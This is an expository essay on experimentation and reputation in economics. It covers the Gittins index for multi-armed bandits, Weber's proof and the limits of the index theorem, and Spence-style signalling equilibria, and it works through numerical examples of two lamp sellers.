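# The Gittins index and reputation-building by patient agents: experimentation, signalling and learning in repeated games

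## Why a patient player accepts a loss today

Economic theory has two explanations for why a person would keep taking a loss she could avoid. She may be experimenting, choosing an option that looks worse today because its result may improve her later choices. Or she may be building a reputation, taking a loss that changes what other people expect of her so that they treat her better afterwards. The standard model of experimentation is the bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown payoffs, and receives a payoff from and learns about only the arm she chooses. The Gittins index, a number that ranks the arms, solves this problem exactly. Reputation has a separate theory, based on repeated games. Both explanations require a patient player, one who gives later payoffs almost the same weight as present ones. An outsider may be unable to tell which explanation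 applies.

A new seller enters a market where buyers name the price. A basic lamp costs her 4 and sells for 4, so it earns her nothing. A good lamp costs her 10, but in her first week she sells one for 4 and loses 6.

Suppose this seller is Ana, whose buyers can judge a lamp at the counter. She does not know whether buyers in the town care about quality. If they do, they will all pay 12 for a good lamp, and otherwise they will all pay 4. She thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. Once a buyer offers 4, she knows that the town does not care about quality, and she sells basic lamps from the next week.

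Now suppose the seller is Bea, whose buyers cannot tell a good lamp from a basic one until they have used it for a week. Bea knows that people pay for quality once they expect it. Her buyers offer 4 because they have no reason to expect quality from a newcomer. Bea foresaw the low offer, so she learns nothing from it, and she brings another good lamp the next week.

Ana and Bea each sold a lamp for 4 that cost 10, but Ana did it to learn about her buyers, while Bea did it so that her buyers could learn about her. Ana stops when the results no longer justify another trial, and Bea stops taking losses once her buyers are convinced. If another seller had already tried good lamps in the town and told Ana the result, she would have had no reason to take the loss, but Bea would still have to demonstrate to her buyers, whatever she was told. If every buyer forgot at once who had sold the lamp, Ana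 would still run her trial, but Bea would have no reason to sell at a loss.

### What the future is worth

Whether either loss is worth taking depends on the discount factor δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on next period's payoff relative to today's. A payoff two periods away gets the weight δ², and so on, so a constant payoff of 1 per period, starting today, is worth

1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1 − δ).

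A payoff of 1 in every period has a discounted total of 10 when the discount factor δ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Multiplying a discounted total by (1 − δ) converts it to an average per period, which makes payoffs comparable across players of different patience.

The same arithmetic describes a player who cares equally about all periods but may not live to see them. If she survives from each period to the next with probability 0.9, she can expect to play 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 periods. A player who expects to leave soon therefore behaves impatiently even if she has no preference for the present. *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* (Fudenberg and He, 2016) models agents who survive each period with probability γ and also discount by δ, so their effective discount factor is γδ. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.98, it is 0.931.

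Ana and Bea discount at an interest rate of 10 per cent a week, a steep rate that keeps the arithmetic simple. Then δ = 1/1.1, about 0.91, and a payoff of 1 in every week from next week onwards is worth 10 today. Before her first sale, Ana expects to gain 2 or lose 6 with equal chances, an average loss of 2. If buyers do care, which has a probability of one half, she earns 2 in every later week, worth 20 today. The trial is therefore worth −2 + 10 = 8, against 0 from basic lamps. It breaks even at δ = 2/3, so a seller less patient than that never offers a good lamp.

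Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980) analyses Bea's case. A newcomer in the model must first sell at the price of the lowest quality, since otherwise anyone could sell rubbish once at a high price and disappear. An established seller gets the cost of her good plus interest on its extra cost over the lowest quality. For Bea's lamps this comes to 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 10.6. She loses 6 in the first week and then earns 0.6 a week, worth 6 today, so the later premiums exactly repay the loss. The premium also removes her incentive to cheat. Once buyers trust her, she could sell them a basic lamp for 10.6, make 6.6 and leave the market, but staying and selling good lamps is also worth 0.6 × 11 = 6.6.

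How fast buyers learn matters as much as how patient the seller is. If Bea's buyers noticed the true quality only half the time, the premium in Shapiro's formula would double to 1.2, because she could cheat for longer before anyone caught her. Bai (2016) found something like this in a field experiment. Sellers who got access to laser branding provided higher quality and made higher profits, so they had a real incentive to build a reputation. After the intervention ended, all the markets returned to where they had started. Bai's estimates suggest that reputation was a poor investment under the old branding because buyers were slow to raise their opinion of a seller. They also suggest that a small seller's extra profit from the new branding did not cover its fixed cost.

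### Beliefs and evidence

In Ana's case one sale settled the question, but an observation usually only shifts the odds. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose Bea's buyers think that one newcomer in five is careful, that a careful seller delivers a good lamp 90 per cent of the time, and that a careless one does so 30 per cent of the time. After one good lamp, the weight on "careful" is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and the weight on "careless" is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The probability that Bea is careful rises from 0.20 to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.24), or about 0.43.

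The result depends heavily on the 30 per cent. If buyers thought that careless newcomers also delivered good lamps 90 per cent of the time in their first week, to pass for careful ones, a good lamp would leave the probability at 0.20. What Bea's buyers learn from her loss therefore depends on who else they think would have taken it. Ana doesn't have this problem as long as her buyers simply pay what a lamp is worth to them.

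Her own problem becomes more realistic if buyers in the town differ and an unknown share of them pays 12. Each sale is then a success or a failure. The Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe her belief about the share. Its two positive parameters, a and b, work as counts of successes and failures, and its mean is a/(a + b). A success adds one to a, and a failure adds one to b (Scully and Terenin, 2025, *The Gittins Index*). Beta(1, 1) treats every share between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A seller who starts there and sees three successes and one failure ends at Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 2/3.

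The counts also record how firmly Ana holds her belief. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(10, 10) both have a mean of one half, but one success moves the mean to 0.67 in the first case and to 0.52 in the second. She gains 2 on a success and loses 6 on a failure, so good lamps break even when three buyers in four pay. Her mean reaches 0.75 after two successes in a row if she starts from Beta(1, 1), but only after twenty if she starts from Beta(10, 10). Both sellers expect the same loss on the first lamp, yet the trial is a far better prospect for the one who knows little. The Gittins index takes this difference into account, whereas a rule that ranked options by their means alone would not.

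According to *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, Rothschild showed in 1974 that a monopolist who does not know the demand for her product often faces a problem like a two-armed bandit. Because every trial reduces her profit, she may never learn what the demand is, even if she follows the best policy. If Ana meets several stingy buyers early on, she goes back to basic lamps. Selling those teaches her nothing about the demand for good ones, so she never discovers that she was unlucky. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) describes the same tension in medicine as learning against earning. A trial has to identify the best treatment and also treat its own patients well, which limits how many of them can receive the doubtful treatments.

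### Types, strategies and equilibrium

Bea's problem belongs to game theory because her buyers respond to what they think she will do. A player's *type* is a characteristic that only she knows, such as her payoffs or ability; Bea's type is whether she is careful. A *strategy* is a plan that specifies an action for every situation the player may face. A player using a *mixed strategy* chooses among actions at random, with set probabilities. A *best response* is a strategy that maximises a player's expected payoff against some given behaviour of the others. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies.

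*Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) uses the product-choice game as a small example. A seller chooses high or low effort while a customer chooses between a custom-made and a standard product. The seller's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Custom | Standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The seller earns one more from low effort than from high effort, whatever the customer does. If the customer expects high effort with probability p, the custom product gives her 3p and the standard product gives her 1 + p, so she prefers custom only if p is above 1/2. She is indifferent if the seller plays a mixed strategy of high effort half the time. In a *one-shot* game, which is played only once, the only Nash equilibrium is low effort with the standard product. Both players then get 1, though both would prefer high effort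 with the custom product.

In a *repeated* game, players face the same situation many times, and a strategy can depend on what has happened so far. Suppose the seller faces a new customer each week who knows the past, and customers buy the custom product as long as she has never shirked, but the standard product forever once she has. Shirking gives her 3 now and 1 a week afterwards, while high effort gives her 2 every week, so she prefers to keep working whenever her discount factor δ is at least 1/2. Low effort and the standard product every week is also an equilibrium, and Mailath and Samuelson point out that any average payoff between 1 and 2 is possible for a patient seller.

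After a hundred weeks of high effort, the remaining game is identical to the game at the start, so nothing in it gives customers a reason to expect more from a seller with a good record than from a new one. This changes if customers are unsure of the seller's type, for instance because there is a small chance that she is a commitment type, who works hard whatever the consequences. Her record is then evidence about her type, so she has a reason to build a good one. Suppose it takes k weeks of high effort to convince customers. She earns 0 instead of 1 in those weeks and 2 a week from then on, a discounted average of 2δᵏ a week, compared with 1 if she gives in. At δ = 0.9 she is willing to wait up to 6 weeks, and at δ = 0.99 up to 68.

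### Where the two theories come from

The bandit problem goes back to work by Thompson in 1933 and was for decades thought hopeless. Scully and Terenin repeat Peter Whittle's story of a well-known colleague who said it was not the sort of problem that *can* be solved. According to Weber's *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, John Gittins and Jones presented the solution in Budapest in 1972 and published it in 1974. Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) modelled workers who buy education partly because employers can see it, whereas they cannot see a worker's ability. Kreps and Wilson's *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) added a little uncertainty about the players' payoffs to a game of Reinhard Selten's, in which a chain store faces one would-be competitor after another and the standard analysis leaves no room for a reputation for toughness. Milgrom and Roberts's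 *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982) showed that a price war that loses money against an early entrant can be rational because it frightens off later ones. Fudenberg and He were the first to combine signalling and the index, in a paper they circulated in 2016 and revised in 2018.

Neither signalling paper covers a player like Bea. Spence confined the analysis to people who enter the market too rarely to invest in a reputation. Fudenberg and He's agents play every period, but they can't build a reputation because each time they meet a random, anonymous partner from a large population. Senders try out signals only to see how receivers respond, but receivers learn from these trials too. Some types have more to gain from a signal and try it more often, so a receiver who has seen enough senders can infer something about the next sender's type from the signal.

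When does the theory of experimentation explain what a patient player's conduct reveals about her type? Suppose that selling good lamps is worth more to careful sellers than to careless ones. Among sellers in Ana's position with the same beliefs and patience, the careful ones will continue the trial at least as long as the careless ones, so persistence is evidence of care. In Bea's position, a careless seller has another reason to persist, because her buyers take persistence as evidence of care.

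## The Gittins index and what patience does to it

Ana has to weigh what good lamps may earn against what basic lamps earn for certain. The Gittins index combines her patience and her beliefs about good lamps into one number, which she can compare with her income from basic lamps. If she had ten risky products instead of one, she could work out the number for each separately and sell the product with the highest number.

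### The index of an arm

In the discounted bandit problem, a player chooses one of several arms in every period, forever. Each arm has a *state*, which sums up everything she knows about it. For Ana's good lamps, the state is her belief about the buyers. The chosen arm gives her a payoff that depends on its state, and then its state changes, possibly at random. The other arms give no payoff, and their states don't change. She wants to maximize her expected total payoff, discounted by δ each period.

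A *stopping time* is a rule for leaving an arm that uses only what the player has seen so far, such as "stop after the first failure". Weber illustrates a rule that isn't a stopping time by quoting a rhyme by David Kendall about making toast, which advises waiting until the toast smokes and taking it out seven seconds before that.

Write r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the payoffs from successive plays of an arm, and E for an expected value. The Gittins index of the arm is the largest value that the ratio

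E[r₀ + δr₁ + … + δ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + δ + … + δ^(τ−1)]

can take for any stopping time τ that allows at least one play. The top line is the expected discounted payoff before she stops, and the bottom line is the expected discounted time that she spends on the arm.

The ratio makes sense even when there is nothing to learn. Weber introduces the problem with two arms whose payoffs are known. Arm A pays 3, 10, 4, 9, 12 and 1 on successive plays, and arm B pays 5, 6, 2, 15, 2 and 7. If both pay nothing after that and δ is 0.9, arm A's ratio is highest over its first five plays. Its discounted payoff over those plays is 29.7 and its discounted time is 4.1, so its index is 7.2. Arm B's ratio is highest over its first four plays, which gives it an index of 6.7. The player should therefore start with arm A, even though it pays 3 on the first play and arm B pays 5.

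The index is also the sure payment per period, λ, that makes a player indifferent to trying the arm. Once she prefers the payment, she will keep it for good, because the arm's state does not change while she is away from it. So she compares taking λ forever with playing the arm up to some stopping time and taking λ forever afterwards. Income after the stopping time is the same in both cases, so the comparison is between the arm's discounted payoff up to that time and λ times the discounted time. These are equal when λ is the ratio above.

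The simplest arm with something to learn pays either 1 in every period or 0 in every period. The player thinks that it pays 1 with probability p, and one play settles the matter. Her best rule is to stop at the first 0. With probability p she then stays for ever, which is worth 1/(1 − δ) in payoff and takes the same amount of discounted time. With probability 1 − p she gets nothing and spends one period. The ratio simplifies to

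p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − δ)).

For p = 0.5 the index is 0.50 at δ = 0, 0.91 at δ = 0.9 and 0.99 at δ = 0.99. If the player had to commit in advance to a fixed number of plays, the ratio would be 0.5 at any discount factor. The index exceeds 0.5 only because she can leave when the arm turns out badly.

In the first version of Ana's problem, a good lamp either earns her 2 a week for ever or loses her 6 once, with equal chances, and δ is 1/1.1. Her expected discounted payoff is 8 and her expected discounted time is 6, so the index of good lamps is 1.33. Basic lamps earn 0, so she tries a good one. If she were offered a job paying more than 1.33 a week, she would take it and never find out what her buyers were like.

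### Beliefs that change gradually

A player cannot learn the value of most arms from one play. An example is an arm that pays 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, with an unknown chance of success. The player starts from the belief Beta(1, 1), which treats all chances as equally likely. The table gives the index for this belief and some others. The figures for 0.5 and 0.75, and the one for Beta(10, 10) at 0.9, come from Katehakis and Derman (1985), *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials*, converted to a payment per period. The rest are Weber's.

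| Belief | Mean | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta(1, 2) | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Beta(10, 10) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

*The Learning Component of Dynamic Allocation Indices* (Gittins and Wang, 1992) defines the learning component as the difference between the index and the player's expected payoff today. At δ = 0.9 it is 0.20 for Beta(1, 1) but only 0.04 for Beta(10, 10), because twenty counts of experience leave little to learn. The learning component can reverse the ranking of two arms by mean payoff. In Weber's table for δ = 0.9, the index is 0.5163 for Beta(2, 3) and 0.5156 for Beta(6, 7), so the player should choose the arm with a mean of 0.40 over the one with a mean of 0.46.

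A simple stopping rule shows where these numbers come from. Under Beta(1, 1), the chance that the first k plays all succeed is 1/(k + 1). If the player stops at the first failure and δ is 0.9, her discounted time is 1 + 0.9/2 + 0.81/3 + … = 2.56 and her discounted payoff is 1/2 + 0.9/3 + 0.81/4 + … = 1.73. The ratio of payoff to time is 0.68. She can raise it slightly, to the true index of 0.7029, by stopping only when the arm's index falls below that starting value. She then stops after a failure on either of the first two plays, but continues after two successes and a failure, because the index is still 0.7072.

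In general a computer has to search for the best rule. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, describes a method based on the sure payment. Pick a trial value λ for the payment. Choose a distant period, say 200 plays ahead, and assume that the player learns nothing after it, so that from then on she compares the arm's mean with λ. Then work backwards. In each state the arm's advantage over the payment is

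V(a, b) = the larger of 0 and m − λ + δ[m V(a + 1, b) + (1 − m) V(a, b + 1)], where m = a/(a + b).

If V is positive in the starting state, λ is too low, and otherwise it is too high. Halving an interval of width 1 fourteen times narrows it to less than 0.0001. Edwards calculated the indices of 5,151 states to that accuracy in just over four minutes.

Katehakis and Derman replace the sure payment with the right to put the arm back into its original state whenever the player likes. She then keeps repeating the arm's best stretch, so her average payoff per period is the index.

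Ana can use the table if an unknown share of her buyers pays for quality. She gains 2 on a success and loses 6 on a failure, so good lamps beat basic ones only if the index for that share is above 0.75. Under Beta(1, 1) and δ = 0.9, the index is 0.70, so she never sells a good lamp. She was eager to try at almost the same patience when a single sale settled the question. Her odds of success are no worse now, but she would need several sales to learn as much and would bear losses in the meantime. If δ were 0.99, stopping at the first failure would already give a ratio of 0.79, so she would start.

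### The index theorem and Weber's proof

Gittins and Jones proved that a player does best by always choosing the arm with the highest current index. Banks and Sundaram (1994) state the theorem in *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index* as follows: an arm is optimal if and only if it has the highest index, so any strategy that chooses a lower-index arm with positive probability is worse. The arms can be drugs, prices, research projects, or the signals available to a sender who does not know how receivers will respond.

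The theorem is surprising because choosing one arm means giving up the others for that period, so one would expect an arm's value to depend on the alternatives. Russo (2023), in *Bandit processes and the Gittins Index Theorem*, repeats another of Whittle's stories, in which the problem so exhausted Allied scientists during the war that someone suggested dropping it over Germany. The problem was hard because of its size. Five arms with 5,151 states each have more than 10¹⁸ combinations of states, and a direct solution needs a decision for each one. With the index, the player solves five small problems instead.

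Weber (1992), in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits*, gave a proof that needs almost no algebra. In it, a casino charges a gambler for every play of an arm and lets her leave when she likes. The *fair charge* is the highest charge that still lets her break even on average. It equals the index, because her winnings until she leaves must cover the charge multiplied by the discounted time she plays. For an arm that is equally likely to pay 1 every time or 0 every time, the fair charge at δ = 0.9 is 0.909. Half the time she loses 0.909 on the first play and leaves, and half the time she gains 0.091 in every period, for a discounted total of 0.909.

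When the arm does badly, its index drops below the charge and the gambler wants to leave. Suppose the casino then lowers the charge to the new index, so that playing on is just worthwhile, and never raises it again. This *prevailing charge* is the lowest index the arm has had so far. The gambler still cannot expect a profit, since at every reduction the casino gives her only a fair bet. She can break even, though, as long as she never leaves while the arm's index is above the prevailing charge, because she would then be giving up a bet that had turned in her favour.

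If she can choose among several arms, each with its own prevailing charge, she cannot expect a profit on any of them, so she cannot expect one overall. Under any strategy, her expected discounted payoffs are at most her expected discounted charges.

The casino earns most if she pays the largest charges first, because discounting makes early payments count for more. She can pay them in that order because the charges on each arm never rise. Her choices affect only when she pays each charge, since an arm does not change while she plays another. In Weber's example, one arm has charges of 10, 10, 9, 5, 5, 3 and the other has 20, 15, 7, 4, 2, 2. Paying the largest first gives the order 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, for a discounted total of 68.2 at δ = 0.9. If she alternated between the arms, beginning with the one that charges 10, the total would be 66.2.

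A player who always chooses the arm with the highest index pays the charges in this order. She also leaves an arm only when its index has just fallen to a new low, so her payoffs equal her charges. Any other strategy has payoffs no greater than its charges, and its charges are no greater than hers. Her payoffs are therefore the highest possible.

### Where the theorem stops working

The proof relies on several assumptions about the arms and about time, and the index policy can go wrong if any of them fails.

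The index policy requires independent arms, meaning that playing one reveals nothing about another. In the town where either all buyers care about quality or none do, suppose Ana could also test the market with a good candle. She breaks even on the candle if buyers care and loses 1 if they do not, and their response tells her what they will pay for lamps. If she starts with the candle, she expects to lose 0.5 today and has an even chance of earning 2 a week from next week. This plan is worth −0.5 + 10 = 9.5, compared with 8 if she starts with a lamp. But candles never earn a profit, so their index is negative and the index policy never selects them. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit*, study a person who packs a toolkit each day and learns the value of a tool only by carrying it, so two toolkits that share a tool are not independent arms.

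An arm must also stay as it is while the player uses another. A bandit problem in which unplayed arms can change is a *restless bandit*. Suppose a trader can make one sale a day. She can sell a jar of honey for 3 on any day, or a ripe pear for 2 today, but tomorrow the pear will be rotten. The honey has the higher index, but selling it first earns only 3, while selling the pear first earns 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7 at δ = 0.9. Some restless bandits can still be solved with an index. *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information* (Fryer and Harms, 2013) models a risky arm whose return rises when the player chooses it and falls when she chooses a safe one, as skills do with practice and neglect. The paper finds that an index of the same form as Gittins's gives the optimal strategy if payoffs satisfy a monotonicity condition.

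According to Banks and Sundaram, Berry and Fristedt showed in 1985 that the theorem requires geometric discounting, in which each period has the same weight relative to the one before. A known final period violates this condition. Suppose only two periods remain and the player does not discount. One arm pays 3 once and then nothing, while another pays 0 on its first play and 5 on its second. Their best averages per period are 3 and 2.5, so the index rule picks the first arm. That leaves no time to collect the 5, and she ends with 3 instead of 5. An approaching end also reduces the value of information. In *Bandit problems with infinitely many arms*, Berry, Chen, Zame and colleagues (1997) describe how arms with a high mean become more attractive as the horizon nears, even if playing them would reveal little.

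The Gittins index is guaranteed to be optimal only if switching between arms costs nothing. Banks and Sundaram proved that if moving to an arm has a cost, no index can be optimal in every problem, even if the cost is a known constant and the index may depend on which arm is in use. Suppose each move costs 1, δ is 0.9, and the player is on an arm that pays 0.7 for certain, worth 7 in total. If the alternative pays a certain 0.81, moving is worth 8.1 − 1 = 7.1, so she should move. The cost of returning is irrelevant because she will never return. If the alternative is equally likely to pay 1 every time or 0 every time, moving is worth −1 + 5 + 0.45 × (7 − 1) = 6.7, so she should stay. With a free return, moving would be worth 7.15, and she should move. How reluctant she should be to leave her current arm therefore depends on the alternative, which an index computed from one arm alone cannot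 take into account. *A Generalized Gittins Index* (Glazebrook and Minty, 2009) treats switching costs as a simple form of restlessness, since leaving an arm changes what it costs to play it next.

An index rule remains optimal when the player pays a fee only once per arm. In Weitzman's problem of Pandora's boxes, a player pays to open boxes and then keeps one prize. Scully and Terenin give an example in which she has already found a prize of 10 and two closed boxes remain, each with an opening fee of 1. One contains 14 or nothing with equal chances. The other is riskier and contains 18 with a probability of one fifth and otherwise nothing. A box's index is the prize in hand that would make her indifferent to opening it, which is 12 for the first box and 13 for the riskier one. She should open the riskier box first, although on its own it is worth only 2.6 after the fee and the other box is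 worth 6. She earns 11.4 on average in this order and 11.3 in the reverse order.

Scully and Terenin argue that the index remains a good guide in many problems where it is no longer optimal. That is true of some search and queueing problems, but extending the claim to arms that respond strategically would be rash, because their behaviour can depend on what they expect the player to do.

### Patience turns into optimism

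The index never falls when δ rises. This is because a player who follows the best stopping rule stays on an arm only while its prospects are worth at least the index, and a more patient player gives those prospects more weight.

How far the index rises with patience depends on which payoffs the player thinks possible. For the arm that always pays 1 or always pays 0, the index tends to 1 as δ approaches 1, for any p above zero. With p = 0.01, it is 0.09 at δ = 0.9, 0.50 at 0.99 and 0.91 at 0.999. At δ = 0.999, the player would give up a certain 0.9 per period to test an arm that is worthless 99 times out of 100, since she loses only one period's payoff if it fails and gains in every later period if it succeeds. The same holds when beliefs change gradually. If payoffs have an upper limit and the player does not rule out an arm whose average is close to it, the index approaches that limit, because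 a very patient player loses little from a long trial relative to what she could gain.

Beta beliefs never rule out a success rate close to 1, so the index of every arm in the table above approaches 1 as δ does. At any given δ, however, the indices differ. For example, at δ = 0.9 the index is 0.70 for Beta(1, 1) but only 0.54 for Beta(10, 10). A patient player therefore tends to prefer the arm she knows less about, unless the better-known arm has a much higher mean.

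Russo (2019), in *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, made this precise for an arm whose payoffs vary around an unknown mean according to a normal distribution. If the player's belief about the mean is also normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the index is

μ + zσ + an error that vanishes as δ approaches 1.

Here z is the δ-quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is 2.33 at δ = 0.99 and 3.09 at δ = 0.999. For example, one arm has μ = 10 and σ = 1, and another has μ = 7.5 and σ = 2. Without the error term, the first arm has the higher index at δ = 0.99 (12.3 against 12.2), but the second has the higher index at δ = 0.999 (13.7 against 13.1), so the more patient player prefers the arm with the lower mean.

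The expression μ + zσ is an *upper confidence bound*, a value that the true mean is unlikely to exceed. Rules that choose the arm with the highest such bound come from a separate literature, which goes back to Lai and Robbins and evaluates simple rules by how much they lose compared with always choosing the best arm. Russo's result shows that a very patient player who maximises her expected payoff behaves much like someone who follows one of these rules, judging each arm by how good it could plausibly be.

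The proof bounds the index using two simpler problems. In the first, which gives the upper bound, a single play reveals the arm's true mean. A player who learns the mean this way would accept a charge at least as high as one who sees only noisy payoffs. In the second, which gives the lower bound, the player tries the arm for a fixed number of periods and then either stays for ever or leaves for ever. As δ approaches 1, she can lengthen the trial enough to learn the mean almost perfectly, but slowly enough that the payoff she gives up during it becomes negligible. For a belief with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, both bounds get ever closer to √(2 log(1/(1 − δ))), and so does z.

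The difference between the square root and z vanishes only slowly as δ approaches 1. At δ = 0.99 the square root is 3.03 and z is 2.33, and at δ = 0.999999 they still differ by 0.5. The two expressions can therefore be far apart for any player of realistic patience, and the formula is a better guide to how the index responds to uncertainty than to its exact value.

Russo also points out that an upper confidence bound ignores how noisy the payoffs are, whereas the index takes noise into account. The number of periods in the proof's trial is about log²(1/(1 − δ)) times the variance of the noise. At δ = 0.99 and a variance of 1, the trial lasts 22 periods out of an effective horizon of 100. With a variance of 25, it would last 531 periods, far beyond that horizon, so the player should explore much less than the bound suggests.

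### Settling on the wrong arm

Even an optimistic player may never discover which arm is best. Suppose that in each period she can take a sure payment of 0.5 or play an arm with an unknown chance of success, and her initial belief about that chance is Beta(1, 1). At δ = 0.75 the index of the unknown arm is 0.62, so she tries it. If the first play fails, her belief becomes Beta(1, 2), the index falls to 0.43, and she takes the sure payment. She then learns nothing more about the unknown arm, so its index stays at 0.43 and she never plays it again.

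Suppose the arm's true success rate is 70 per cent. At this discount factor she abandons the arm as soon as failures outnumber successes. She has a 30 per cent chance of doing so after one play, and a chance of 0.3/0.7, or about 43 per cent, of ever doing so. At δ = 0.9 she stays until failures outnumber successes by two, and the probability that she ever leaves drops to (0.3/0.7)², or about 18 per cent. More patience lowers it further but not to zero, because a long enough run of failures would still make her leave.

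The monopolist in Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974) is in the same position. Each price is an arm, and she may never learn the demand for her product. Two monopolists who face the same demand can settle on different prices if their early customers happened to differ.

None of these players has made a mistake. Given what she has seen, each expects to gain less from another trial of the abandoned arm than she would give up by making it, and only someone who knew the true success rate could tell her that she was wrong. She could avoid getting stuck on the worse arm if she could watch another player who was still trying the abandoned one. Without such help, a player's permanent choice of one arm is weak evidence that it is better, because it shows only that the other came to look too poor to test again.

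### How people play bandits

Hudja and Woods (2025), in *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit*, tested how closely people follow the optimal policy. They recruited 215 American college students online and gave each 30 bandit problems. In the basic version, which 54 students played, a subject repeatedly drew a ticket from one of two boxes. Each box held 1,000 tickets, and every number of red tickets from 0 to 1,000 was equally likely. A red ticket paid 50 cents and a blue one paid nothing. After each draw the problem continued with a probability of 0.96, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.96 and gives 25 draws on average. Subjects knew all of this, so their starting belief should have been close to Beta(1, 1) for each box.

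Hudja and Woods simulated a million problems under the index policy for comparison. They counted a choice as experimentation if the subject took the box with the lower expected payoff, given the draws so far.

| | Index policy | Subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experimentation | 3% | 18% |
| Switching to the other box | 11% | 12% |
| Choosing the box that was truly better | 82% | 73% |

The optimal rate of experimentation is low, even for a fairly patient player. The two boxes usually differ a lot, so after a few draws the box with the higher index normally also has the higher mean. The subjects chose the worse-looking box six times as often as an optimal player would, yet found the better box less often.

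Subjects chose their extra experiments poorly. When two boxes have the same expected payoff, the index policy favours the one with fewer draws, because another draw from it is more informative. If that box was not the one they had just used, subjects chose it less than 20 per cent of the time. They also switched boxes after 6 per cent of successes, which the optimal policy never does, and after 21 per cent of failures. Even when Hudja and Woods controlled for the full record of both boxes, a failure on the last draw made a switch more likely.

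Part of the 18 per cent may not be experimentation in the economic sense. The measure assumes that subjects work out the expected payoffs correctly, so a student who misjudged which box had the better record would be counted as exploring. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because players who were otherwise optimal would have to choose at random a third of the time to produce that much apparent experimentation. Of the rules that Hudja and Woods compared, the one that best described most subjects was to lean towards the box with better results but be reluctant to leave the box used last. Subjects improved within each problem. They experimented in 26 per cent of draws 2 to 10 and in 13 per cent after draw 25, and their choice of the better box rose from 64 to 79 per cent.

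## Signals, types and beliefs in a single encounter

The payoffs from the boxes in Hudja and Woods's experiment did not depend on who drew from them. A sender who tries out signals faces a different kind of arm, because her payoff depends on another person's response, which depends on what he thinks the signal reveals about her. Economists usually study how he should interpret the signal in a signalling game that the two play only once. The sender knows her type and chooses a signal. The receiver sees the signal but not the type, and chooses an action. He also knows the *prior*, the probability of each type before anyone sends a signal. Both players' payoffs can depend on the type, the signal and the action. The examples in Kreps and Sobel (1994), *Signalling*, include owners of sound used cars offering warranties and strong deer growing antlers large enough to be a handicap.

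### Education as a signal

In Spence's example, low-type workers produce 1 and high-type workers produce 2. Employers cannot see a worker's type before they hire her, but they can see her education, and they pay her what they expect her to produce. Getting y units of education costs a low type y and a high type y/2. Education does not change what either type produces.

Suppose employers believe that anyone with at least y* of education is a high type and anyone with less is a low type. Workers then choose either y* or no education, since any other amount costs more without raising the wage. A low type prefers none if 1 > 2 − y*, and a high type prefers y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold for any y* between 1 and 2, and the employers' beliefs are then correct. This is a *separating equilibrium*, in which different types send different signals. At y* = 1.2 a high type keeps 1.4 after the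 cost of her education, and at y* = 1.8 she keeps only 1.1, though employers can tell the types apart equally well. If half of all workers were high types and nobody could signal, employers would pay everyone 1.5, which is more than either type keeps in any of these equilibria.

The same market also has *pooling equilibria*, in which all types send the same signal. With equal numbers of each type, suppose employers take anyone with less than 0.4 of education for a low type, and think anyone with 0.4 or more is equally likely to be either. They pay 1 to the first group and 1.5 to the second. By getting 0.4 of education, a low type keeps 1.1 and a high type keeps 1.3, so both do it. Employers learn nothing from the qualification because everyone has it, but any worker who went without it would be worse off. Employers' beliefs about people with less education might be quite wrong, but as Spence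 points out, no evidence can contradict them because nobody chooses those levels.

### Where Bayes' rule gives no answer

A Nash equilibrium allows the receiver to respond to an off-path signal in any way at all, because he never has to carry out the response. Kreps and Sobel's example is a receiver who threatens to blow up the world if he sees a certain signal. No one sends it, so the threat costs him nothing. *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium* excludes such threats. In the version that Wolitzky (2024) gives in *Lecture 3*, it has three conditions:

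- Each type sends a signal that maximises her expected payoff, given how the receiver responds to every signal.
- After a signal that some type sends, the receiver works out his belief by Bayes' rule and chooses a best response to it.
- After an off-path signal, the receiver chooses a best response to some belief about the sender's type.

The last condition is still weak, because it lets the receiver hold any belief after an unexpected signal. He can no longer threaten a response that no belief would justify, but he can, in Kreps and Sobel's phrase, threaten "with beliefs". He can assume that an unexpected signal comes from the worst type and respond accordingly, which may be enough to stop every type from sending it.

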